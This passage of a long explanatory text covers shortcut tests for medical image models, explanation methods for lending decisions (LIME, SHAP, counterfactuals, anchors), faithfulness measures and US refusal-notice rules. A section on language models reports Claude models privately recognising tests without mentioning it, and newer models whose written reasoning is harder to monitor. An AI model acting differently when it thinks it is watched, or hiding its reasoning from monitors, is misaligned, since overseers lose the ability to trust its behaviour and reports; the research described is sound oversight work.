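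The reply correctly identifies the fault but does not show that testing would have found it. A test against recorded deaths gives the same good result however the hospital plans to use the predictions. Testing the second use would require outcomes for asthma patients who did not get intensive care, and no responsible hospital would withhold treatment to produce them. The lender similarly lacks outcomes for applicants it refused. Somebody had to notice that the label did not suit the decision, and the strange asthma rating was a good clue.

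A model takes a shortcut when it gets answers right by using a cue that the test was not meant to reward. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in six collections of multiple-choice questions about medical images. A panel of models averaged 62.6% with the image, question and answer options, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the answer options. Some of the accuracy without the image is legitimate, since a written case history is medical evidence. But picking an answer because it is longer and more detailed than the others does not show medical skill. When the researchers edited 306 questions to remove that cue while keeping the correct answer, accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points.

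In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) put 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays to eight systems. One system that received only the text of the question scored 55.3%, beating two systems that also received the X-ray, one of which answered yes to every question. In a part of the test where every X-ray showed the condition in question, the text-only system scored 91.8%. A buyer who saw only that score would probably think the system could read X-rays.

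### What a tester can learn by changing the inputs

The argument so far applies to tests that compare a model's outputs with labels on a fixed set of cases, but not to every test. A tester who cannot read the model can still learn a good deal about what it depends on by changing an input and watching the output.

Choosing better test cases is a first step. Lotfinia and colleagues also averaged a system's accuracy on X-rays with the condition and its accuracy on X-rays without it. A system that always gives the same answer scores 50% on this measure, and the text-only system scored 49.4%. The lender could similarly test model A within a single postcode, where differences in postcode cannot help it. Such scores can expose a particular shortcut, but only if someone has thought of it beforehand.

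To learn whether the other systems used the image, Lotfinia and colleagues kept each question the same and replaced the X-ray, once with one from a patient with the same answer and once with one from a patient with the opposite answer. Four systems changed about half of their originally correct answers when the right answer reversed and far fewer when it stayed the same, so they were using the image, but not reliably. A fifth changed its answers about equally often in both cases, so it was reacting to the change of image but not to the condition.

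Swapping the whole picture changes many things at once. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, changed only the relevant part. They used editing software to erase a lesion, such as a polyp or tumour, and fill in the area. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion alone. Their main measure is

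share of erased images on which the model no longer reports the lesion − the same share for control images

A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and so does one that only detects editing. A model that depended entirely on the lesion would score 1.

Nine current commercial models answered correctly on 83% to 89% of the images that contained a lesion. After the lesion was erased, they still reported it on 41% to 62% of images, and their scores on the main measure ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol were within two percentage points of each other on the lesion images. On the erased images, Gemini 4 Argon still reported a lesion 41% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, a difference that mostly did not show up in the ordinary accuracy test.

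These percentages are not rates of medical error. Specialists examined 36 of the erased images and accepted only 20 as free of the lesion, so in some of the others the models may have been responding to something still visible. On the 20 accepted images, the models reported the lesion 43% of the time, with a margin from 32% to 56%. None reported a lesion when shown a plain grey image, so they were not answering from the question alone. They may have been responding to the surrounding tissue or to traces of the edit.

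The lender can run the same kind of experiment more easily by swapping postcodes among the borrowers in the 10,000 loans, changing nothing else, and running both models again. This should change many of model A's decisions but few of model B's. The lender compares each model's new decisions with its old ones, so it needs no repayment records and can include applicants it refused. An outside auditor could do this too, if the lender let it submit test applications.

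Shuffling postcodes creates some unlikely applicants, such as a very high earner in a district where nobody earns much, and a model's output for them may reveal little about how it treats real applicants. Related features can also hide each other's effects. If model A uses both employment gaps and years in the current job, changing one may have little effect because the other carries much of the same information. A count of changed decisions describes the model across thousands of borrowers, but postcode may have made no difference to the decision about the woman whom the lender refused.

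## Choosing and producing an explanation

Before choosing a method, the lender has to know who will use the explanation, what they will do with it, and whether it concerns one decision or the whole system. For example, swapping postcodes among 10,000 borrowers helps a developer understand model A, but it does not tell the woman whose application was refused whether to correct her file, pay off a debt or try another lender.

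### Matching the explanation to its use

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) distinguish three things a person may want from an explanation: to understand the decision, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change to get a different result next time. A one-sentence explanation rarely does all three. The woman needs to know what income figure the lender used if it recorded her income wrongly, and how much more she would have to earn to be approved if the figure is right.

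Staff and officials have other needs. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, read the EU's AI Act as requiring the provider of a high-risk system, such as one for credit scoring, to document the system's design and logic and help the organisation using it to interpret the output. That organisation must in turn give the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

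| Who needs it | What they want to do | Scope | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Check the facts that counted against her | One decision | The terms of a readable model, or Shapley values |
| Refused applicant | Get a loan next time | One decision | Counterfactuals about facts she can change |
| Loan officer | See whether a refusal is routine | One decision | A sufficient rule, or similar past cases |
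| Developer | Investigate an odd output | One decision | Local approximation |
| Developer | Find a feature with too much influence | Whole system | Effect curves |
| Regulator | Judge whether the criteria are acceptable | Whole system | A readable model |

The lender can use a model that people can read, or keep an opaque one and run a second program to describe what the model does. Developers call this description a post-hoc explanation. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) gives the usual argument for readable models in high-stakes decisions, which is that a post-hoc explanation may misrepresent how the model works.

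A small example makes the methods easier to compare. Suppose the lender also offers a secured loan, on which a default costs only one and a half times what a repaid loan earns. It can therefore afford to refuse only applicants whose risk is above 40%, instead of 20%. The model for this loan uses two yes-or-no features and predicts these risks of default:

| | No high debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
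| Income not low | 10% | 30% |
| Low income | 20% | 60% |

A man with a low income and high debt applies. His predicted risk is 60%, so the lender refuses him.

### Models simple enough to read

One readable model is a scorecard, which adds up points, as the Catalan scoring sheets do, and compares the total with a cut-off. A generalised additive model works the same way but can use a curve for each feature instead of fixed points:

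y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a starting value and each f gives the contribution of one feature. The curve for income might fall steeply at first and then level off. To explain a decision, the lender reads off the contributions. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that each contribution is very easy to isolate because they are added together. No second program has to estimate them, so the explanation is faithful as long as the lender reports it honestly.

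In an additive model, however, a feature's contribution cannot depend on the other features. In the example, low income adds 10 points to the risk of someone without high debt and 30 points to the risk of someone with it. If the four groups are the same size, the best-fitting additive model starts at 5% and adds 20 points for low income and 30 for high debt. It predicts 5%, 25%, 35% and 55%, and each prediction is off by five points. If the lender refuses applicants with a predicted risk above 40%, these errors don't change any decisions. If it refuses those above 20%, it wrongly turns away people who have a low income but not high debt. Developers can fix this by adding a term for the pair of features, but each such term makes the model harder to read.

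Outsiders can read a model only if the lender gives them its points or curves. The points also do not show why the model gives people's circumstances the weights it does. *FlagGAM* (2026) describes an additive model built from readable rules, with credit screening as a possible use. It warns that the rules may reflect bias, faulty measurement or quirks of sampling, and that users should not treat them as causal thresholds unless experts in the field have validated them.

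A readable model can also predict from similar cases. The lender finds the past borrowers most like the applicant and bases the prediction on what happened to them. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* compares this with medicine and law, where practitioners check decisions against earlier cases. The explanation "Seven of the ten most similar borrowers defaulted" is easy to understand, but producing it requires access to the old records, and it doesn't explain why the lender considers those ten people similar.

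Developers can get an overview of an opaque model by plotting effect curves, using only its inputs and outputs. A partial dependence plot shows the model's average prediction as developers change one feature for everyone and keep the others fixed. Suppose low income adds 30 points for the quarter of applicants with high debt and 10 points for the rest. The plot shows low income adding 15 points (0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 30), which is not the effect for any applicant. A separate curve for each person would show both effects, but a chart with thousands of curves is hard to read.

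### Local linear approximation

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", approximates an opaque model with a simple formula that is roughly right near one applicant. The software works in four steps:

1. It generates many altered copies of the applicant, for example with a different income or debt.
2. It runs the model on each copy and records the predicted risk.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that are most like the applicant.
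4. It fits a linear formula to the results and reports the features with the largest coefficients.

If z is a copy, f(z) the model's prediction for it and w(z) its weight, the software looks for the formula g that minimises

Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

plus a penalty for using many features.

An auditor can use LIME without seeing the code, provided the lender lets them submit made-up applicants and returns the scores. But the result depends on how quickly the weights fall with distance, which somebody has to choose. In the example, if all four combinations count equally, LIME gives 20 points to low income and 30 to high debt. If it counts only the refused man's exact profile and the two that differ from it in one feature, it gives 30 and 40. The second formula fits those three profiles perfectly but predicts a risk of −10% for someone with neither problem. LIME also generates the copies at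 random, so two runs can give the same person different reasons.

### Shapley values

In the 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its members according to what each contributed. The explanation method SHAP applies this to a model's features. It starts from a baseline applicant, switches the features one at a time to the real applicant's values, and records how much each switch changes the prediction. Because these changes can depend on the order of the switches, SHAP averages them over every possible order.

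In the example, suppose the baseline is someone with neither problem and a risk of 10%.

| Order of the switches | Low income adds | High debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 20 − 10 = 10 | 60 − 20 = 40 |
| Debt, then income | 60 − 30 = 30 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Average | **20** | **30** |

The two values add up to 50 points, exactly the gap between the baseline's 10% and the applicant's 60%. LIME does not guarantee this. The general formula for feature i, out of a set N of n features, is

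φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the prediction when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

If the baseline is instead someone with a low income and no high debt, the baseline risk is 20%. High debt then gets all 40 points and income gets none, because the applicant's income is the same as the baseline's. Both calculations are exact and describe the same model and applicant, but the first compares him with people who have neither problem and the second with people on similar incomes. A lender that did not want to admit to penalising low income could choose the second baseline without reporting anything false, so an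 explanation of this kind should always state its baseline.

The baseline is usually a sample of real applicants, so whoever runs SHAP needs that sample as well as the ability to query the model. A model with 20 features has more than a million sets to evaluate, and most software estimates the values from a selection of them. Sovrano and colleagues caution that such approximations can make the explanation less faithful.

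Shapley values also do not show what it would take for the man to get below the 40% threshold, because they only divide up his 60% risk. He cannot work it out by subtracting them, either. If he cleared his debts, the model would put his risk at 20%, not the 30% he might expect from subtracting the 30 points assigned to debt.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the decision to change. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person denied a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have received it on £45,000. In their definition, all the other variables stay constant. The software searches for an alternative applicant x′ who is as close as possible to the real applicant x and would get the loan:

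minimise d(x, x′) such that f(x′) ≤ threshold

The distance d has to put different features on a common scale to compare a rise in income with an extra year in a job. Choosing the scale involves judging which changes count as small.

The refused man has two counterfactuals: his risk would be 30% if his income were not low, and 20% if his debt were not high. Both are below the lender's 40% cutoff, so either change would reverse the decision, even though the Shapley values from the 10% baseline rank debt above income. If the lender refused everyone above 20%, only the change in debt would reverse it.

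Wachter and colleagues argue that several counterfactuals often help more than the single closest one, since a person may be unable to make the smallest change. Someone who cannot earn more may still be able to pay off a credit card. A single counterfactual also leaves out much of the basis for a decision. The lender could truthfully tell the refused man, "You would have got the loan if your income had not been low," without revealing that his debts also counted against him.

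Searching for counterfactuals requires little access to the model. A tester can submit altered applications and watch for an approval, without seeing the code or even the scores. Wachter and colleagues therefore think counterfactuals can serve applicants without forcing companies to disclose their models. But a counterfactual only describes the model, and a person who acts on it may change more than one fact. If the man raised his income by changing jobs, a model that counted years in the current job would lower his score for the move. The lender may also have replaced the model by the time he applies again.

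### Rules sufficient for an outcome

A loan officer may want to know when the system's decision is settled whatever the rest of the file contains. Anchors, another post-hoc method, produces an if-then rule for this. The software starts with an empty rule and adds conditions taken from the applicant, such as "high debt". For each candidate rule it generates random applicants who meet the conditions, runs the model on them, and measures the rule's precision:

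precision = share of applicants meeting the rule who get the same decision

It stops when precision reaches a level the user has set, such as 95%, and gives priority to rules that apply to more people. For the refused man, high debt alone is not sufficient, because people with high debt and a better income get the loan, so his rule is "low income and high debt". If the lender refused everyone with debt above 20%, "high debt" would be enough.

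The method requires only the decisions on made-up applicants. The rule does not show how close the man came to approval or what would have helped him. Its precision depends on how the software generates the random applicants, because a rule that holds for 95% of them may hold less often for real applicants.

Sovrano and colleagues rated these methods from 1 to 5 on several properties. For stability, meaning that similar cases get similar explanations, LIME, anchors and DiCE (a program that searches for varied counterfactuals) all got 1, while SHAP got 4. SHAP also got 5 for including the features that influence the output and excluding the rest, but only when the software computes the values exactly. ChatGPT drafted the ratings and the researchers revised them against the literature, so the ratings are informed opinion. Even an exact SHAP value depends on its baseline, and the lender still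 has to check a particular explanation against the system.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

A lender may accept that readable models are easier to explain and still keep model A because it expects a readable model to make more mistakes. A large comparison suggests that this expectation is often wrong. Researchers ran opaque and readable models on nearly 100 benchmark classification datasets. According to their summary in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, they found no trade-off between accuracy and readability on almost 70% of the datasets. The loss of accuracy from using a readable model was small on most datasets but very large on a few, so a lender can infer little from the average about its own data.

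*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* suggests that the large losses arise when additive models are used to predict outcomes that depend mainly on combinations of many features. On tabular data (rows and columns, such as loan records), additive models remain competitive with neural networks, particularly when the dataset is small. But the strongest models on such data are usually gradient-boosted decision trees, in which hundreds of small trees each correct the errors of the previous ones, and these generally outperform deep neural networks too.

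*XNNTab* (2025) makes that harder comparison for a neural network designed to be readable. The network was more accurate than standard readable models on nearly all the datasets and tied with logistic regression, a simple additive method, on one. On several datasets it was slightly less accurate than XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. So standard readable models lost some accuracy, and a better design recovered most of it. However, the network's developers ran the comparison, and developers tend to tune their own method most carefully.

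Nobody can tell the lender in advance which readable method to use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen of them on 216 real datasets. The ranking was fairly stable for predicting a quantity, with explainable boosting machines (a kind of additive model) and symbolic regression (a search for a short formula) at the top. There was no stable ranking for sorting cases into classes, such as default and repayment, and the usual measures of a dataset's complexity did not help predict one. Methods that aim for the smallest possible model took significantly longer to train.

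The lender therefore has to try several readable models on its own loans and work out what each would cost. Suppose the best of them is additive and would refuse 1,350 of the 2,000 defaulters and 1,050 of the 8,000 who repaid. It is 83% accurate, one point below model A. At the same costs as before, the lender would earn 6,950 − 4 × 650 = 4,350 units with it, compared with 4,600 with model A. The lender would give up about 5% of its earnings and refuse another 50 people who would have repaid, but it could give every applicant reasons taken directly from the model. Whether that trade is worthwhile is debatable, but the lender could no longer claim that it had no readable alternative.

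### Explanations written by language models

All the methods so far produce numbers or conditions, which a lender can have a language model turn into a letter. The letter may include a plausible reason that was not in the method's output, but someone can catch this by comparing the two.

The reasons are harder to check when the language model also made the decision, for example by reading a job application and recommending rejection. If the employer then asks it for reasons, the answer is more generated text. That text may match what led to the recommendation, or it may just be what people usually write when they reject a candidate. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This is better evidence because the answer can depend on it, but the written reasoning can still be incomplete.

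Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of whether the company's Claude models would take destructive actions, such as deleting important files, while writing code. A tool for reading the model's internal activity found signs in 16% of cases that the model recognised the situation as a test, although it never mentioned this in writing. In real conversations, the figure was below 1%. These figures depend on the tool's accuracy, but the large difference between tests and ordinary use suggests that the tool was detecting something real.

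Models' written reasoning may be getting less complete. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An employer that upgrades to a newer model may get a poorer record of the reasons for its recommendations, even if the recommendations improve.

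### Reading a network's internal activity

Between its input and its output, a neural network computes long lists of numbers called activations. If researchers could read these, they would not have to rely on what the model writes about itself. Anthropic's tool, the natural language autoencoder, translates activations into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the average squared error as small as possible:

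L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. On a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect, the trained pairs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

The formula rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activation, whether or not they are true or even readable. To keep them readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from that starting point. They also tested whether the descriptions correspond to anything the model uses. In one couplet, the description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations included "rabbit" before the model had written the word. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, converted the edited text back into activations and used the difference to adjust the model.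 This changed the rhyme about half the time, which is good evidence that the description captured part of the model's plan, though the failures suggest it missed some of it.

The tool has also helped to find faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In a more controlled test, Anthropic gave a model a hidden motivation and had an automated auditor look for it. The tool clearly improved the auditor's success rate, from less than 3% of attempts to between 12% and 15%, but most attempts still failed.

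The main weakness is that the descriptions contain false statements. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text in which it did not appear. A reader can check that kind of claim against the text, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning this way. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the rate of false claims does not fall with training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased as the descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour. Chen's alternative training method slowed this increase while keeping the descriptions useful. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) extended the tool so that it makes fewer false claims and can read several layers of the network at once, but found that long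 training can make it worse at some auditing tasks.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a more basic objection in its title. A description can be good enough to pick out one activation from many without showing how that activation affected the output. A rejected job applicant has little reason to care that the model represented her age if the recommendation did not depend on it. Experiments like the rabbit edit can test for that dependence, but researchers have to run one for each claim.

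Other researchers study the network's individual units, or neurons, directly. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons can be interpreted, although most of the field had long considered this hopeless because a single neuron seemed to respond to unrelated things. When they switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in an open model from the Qwen family, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Using short descriptions of neurons, another model could also distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is easier than telling apart two passages on the same subject. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in another Qwen model have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately.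 Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says the number depends on where one sets the thresholds.

Knowing what individual neurons do is far from enough to explain a decision that involves thousands of them. In practical tests reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

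Two of the leading research teams have stopped treating a full explanation as their main goal. In December 2025 Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems. A year later Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that could help within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

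An employer that rents a language model through a vendor's interface normally cannot use these tools, because it does not receive the model's activations. It could instead run an open model on its own computers, and Anthropic has released code and trained translators for several such models. But Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods, so an employer should not copy a single description into a rejection letter.

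## Checking that an explanation is true to the system

Suppose the lender writes to tell the woman it refused that her income was too low. This explanation of model A's decision may be false. Model A relies mostly on postcode and gaps in employment, so her income may have had almost nothing to do with the refusal. The accuracy test cannot show whether the explanation is true, since model A would be 84% accurate whatever reasons the lender gave, or if it gave none.

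To test the letter's explanation, someone has to compare it with what the model does. The tester raises the applicant's stated income, changes nothing else and runs model A again. If her predicted risk hardly changes, low income on its own was not the reason.

An explanation that passes this test can reveal a fault. For the borrower whose file contained a stranger's default, "a previous default" would have been a faithful explanation, although he had never defaulted. He could have used it to get the file corrected.

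### Three measures of faithfulness

A tester has to decide which changes to make to an application and how far the output should move in response. Researchers have built these decisions into many formulas, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) begins with three. In each, s(x) is the model's score in favour of the decision, which for a refusal is the predicted risk of default.

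Infidelity applies to feature attributions, the explanations that give each feature a number:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the list of contributions and I is a change to the applicant's features, drawn at random from a set the tester has chosen. With yes-or-no features, φ·I is the sum of the contributions of the features the tester switches off, which is the fall in risk the explanation predicts. The rest of the formula is the actual fall in risk. Lower infidelity is better.

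The other two measures apply to an explanation that names a set of features R:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Sufficiency measures how far the system's score falls when a tester removes everything except the features named in the explanation. A low figure is good, because the score barely falls if those features are enough to produce the decision. Comprehensiveness measures the fall when the tester removes the named features instead, which should be large if the decision depends on them. Both measures come from work on text, where a tester can delete words. A loan application cannot have a blank where the income should be, so the lender has to put in another value, and the result depends on the value chosen.

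These two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. The lender's model for secured loans gave a 60% risk to a man with a low income and high debt. Suppose the lender adds a third feature, a short credit history. The man has this too, and his risk rises to 80%. One explanation of his refusal names low income and another names high debt.

| Explanation | Risk if only this fact is kept | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Risk if only this fact is removed | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
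|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 20% | 80 − 20 = 60 | 35% | 80 − 35 = **45** |
| High debt | 30% | 80 − 30 = **50** | 50% | 80 − 50 = 30 |

High debt is the better explanation by sufficiency, but low income is better by comprehensiveness. Both results are calculated correctly. High debt alone raises the predicted risk more than low income alone does. But in this model, a short credit history counts heavily against people with low incomes and hardly at all against people with high debts, so removing low income lowers the predicted risk more than removing high debt does.

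Even a single measure can reverse its ranking of two explanations if the tester switches off features differently. In the earlier two-feature version of the model, LIME gave low income and high debt either 20 and 30 points or 30 and 40, depending on its settings. If the tester switches off one feature at a time, the risk falls by 30 points for income and 40 for debt, so the second explanation has an infidelity of 0 and the first, which is 10 points out each time, has an infidelity of 100. If the tester always switches off both together, the risk falls by 50 points. The first explanation predicts this exactly, while the second predicts a fall of 70 and has an infidelity of 400.

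Shanklin and colleagues prove that no two of the three measures always agree. Their proof uses one model, one input and three explanations, and each measure ranks a different explanation first. The model is fairly ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

### Why the measures disagree

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in a common form and find that they differ in three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results into one number. Some check whether the attributions predict changes in the score. Others check whether the score depends on the named features, or whether those features are enough to sustain it.

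Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because the explanation leaves unclear what is being claimed. Better measurement would not bring them together, they argue, because each formula already computes its own quantity exactly. "High debt" could mean that the man would have got the loan without the debt, or that the debt was enough for a refusal whatever else was in his file. Both are claims about the model's behaviour, and a tester can check either one, but only after deciding which is meant.

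They also consider whether researchers simply have different ideas of what faithfulness is, and conclude that the eight measures share one idea. That conclusion partly reflects how they chose the measures, all of which judge an explanation by the model's outputs for altered inputs. Someone who thinks an explanation must match the model's internal computation has a different idea of faithfulness, which measures of this form can't represent.

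The lender's claim that "our explanations are faithful" is incomplete unless it specifies the measure, the altered applications and the values that replaced the removed ones. The lender should also make these choices before seeing the results, for the same reason that it sets its threshold before the accuracy test. Otherwise, with eight measures to pick from, it could probably find one that makes almost any explanation look faithful.

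### Unstable and uninformative explanations

A simpler check is to run the explanation method twice on the same applicant and compare the results, which may differ with LIME. If the main reason in the woman's letter changes from one run to the next, the letter depends partly on chance. The lender should also repeat the explanation with other reasonable settings, such as a different baseline, and for invented applicants who differ from her only slightly. If model A's outputs for two similar applicants are very different, faithful explanations should differ too, so the tester has to look at the outputs alongside the explanations.

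An organisation can also design its explanations to hide problems with its model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) think misleading explanations come more from expecting any explanation of a single decision to describe an arbitrarily complex model than from badly designed methods. They prove a version of this for tabular data.

Their proof depends on what an explanation lets an outsider rule out. Suppose the outsider knows only that the lender uses a decision tree. The woman's result narrows the possible models to the trees that would give her that result, and the explanation narrows them further to the trees that would also produce that explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if the remaining trees can produce fewer patterns of decisions on a random sample of other applicants than the trees that were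 possible before it. If the tree can be any depth, SHAP values and anchors are not informative, because every pattern of decisions about the other applicants that was possible before the explanation is still possible after it. Counterfactuals are also uninformative when the model could be any smooth function. Giving the outsider a handful of explanations instead of one does not solve the problem.

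This is a worst-case result, since the possible trees include some so intricate that no lender would train them. The proof also doesn't make any explanation false. An applicant who learns she would have been approved with £5,000 more income still learns something true about that exact application, even if she can conclude nothing about one with £6,000 more. The same methods become informative once the outsider knows that the tree is shallow, or that the model's output cannot change sharply between similar applicants. A lender could therefore make its explanations more useful by disclosing such limits, if its model has them.

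### What a US refusal notice must contain

For US lenders, faithfulness is a legal duty as well as a technical property. Regulation B, as quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, requires lenders to give specific, principal reasons and doesn't let them tell an applicant merely that she failed to achieve a qualifying score. Neither "Your predicted risk was above 20%" nor "our system is 84% accurate" would therefore be acceptable.

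The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, publishes an official interpretation of these rules. Under its *Comment for 1002.9*, a creditor that refuses an application based on a credit scoring system must give only reasons that relate to factors the system actually scored, and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The ban on omissions stops a lender from giving a true but minor reason to avoid admitting an embarrassing major one. The creditor must disclose a principal factor even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with creditworthiness; the interpretation's example is "age of automobile". If postcode was a principal reason for model A's refusal, the lender has to say so.

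A creditor explaining a refusal need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice may list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The creditor need not give a set number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. If the application passed the scoring stage and a loan officer then refused it, the reasons must come from the officer's review. A separate law requires passing on the key factors behind a credit score, but doing so does not satisfy the duty to explain the refusal.

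Many creditors use a checklist of common reasons from the regulation's sample forms. Under the forms' instructions, which CustomsMobile reproduces from the Federal Reserve's version of Regulation B, creditors should add or substitute reasons where the list does not fit. A creditor that ticks a reason it did not use does not meet the requirement.

### The withdrawn circulars and the rules that remain

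In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB stated that creditors must still give specific reasons when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. Greenberg Traurig's *Complex Lending Algorithms Cannot Excuse Failure to Provide Specific Principal Reasons* (2022) reported that the agency would not accept as an excuse that a creditor's technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand". In a second circular, *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), the CFPB considered whether a creditor using such a model may rely on the sample checklist when the listed reasons are inaccurate or too general.

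Many compliance guides still cite these circulars, but neither is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both among the dozens of documents the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), gives the agency's general reasons for the whole batch: it wanted guidance only where necessary and where it would reduce compliance burdens, it was cutting back enforcement, and nobody had a strong claim to rely on generally non-binding documents. The notice does not single out either circular as a misreading of the law, and it describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

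Because the circulars only interpreted existing duties, their withdrawal did not remove any. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the requirements of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the official interpretation of Regulation B still stand. A later rule changed parts of the regulation from 21 July 2026, but not the duty to give reasons. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists the rule's three subjects as disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes.

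A lender that uses an opaque model must still give specific and accurate reasons. The risk of getting caught may have changed, since the CFPB said it would reduce its enforcement to what statute requires. It also noted that other federal agencies and the states share many of its responsibilities.

### Picking the principal reasons

The official interpretation describes two methods for choosing the reasons. In the first, the lender finds the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. The second uses the average for all applicants instead. Any other method that gives substantially similar results is also acceptable. Both methods suit a scorecard, but Model A has no separate points for each factor, so the lender first has to estimate how much each one contributed.

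Researchers at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, proposed a way to do this with Shapley values, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The method groups related features into factors that an applicant could understand, such as credit history. Its baseline is a reference profile that the bank would approve. The notice lists the factors with the largest Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues use this method to show how an explanation's purpose can settle some choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open.

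The setting can narrow the choice of reference profile. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their method with a very favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every feature, though they also discussed others. A notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving her, and it should help her see where she fell short. Both purposes favour comparing her with somebody who was only just approved. The first method in the official interpretation also supports this comparison. If she were compared with an outstanding applicant, she might learn that she lacks a twenty-year credit history, even though most people who got the loan lacked one too.

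Deciding what to do is harder when factors work together. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in log-odds, a rescaled version of predicted risk. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the 4 equally between credit history and credit use, giving each 2, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the notice. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

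Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this example but fail in others. Suppose the model adds a penalty if at least one of two factors is bad, and both are bad. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would seem to matter. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave the question open. In their first example, the lender could avoid the problem by listing all four factors, since nothing limits a notice to two. With more factors, it would have to choose which to list.

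### True reasons that leave a person refused

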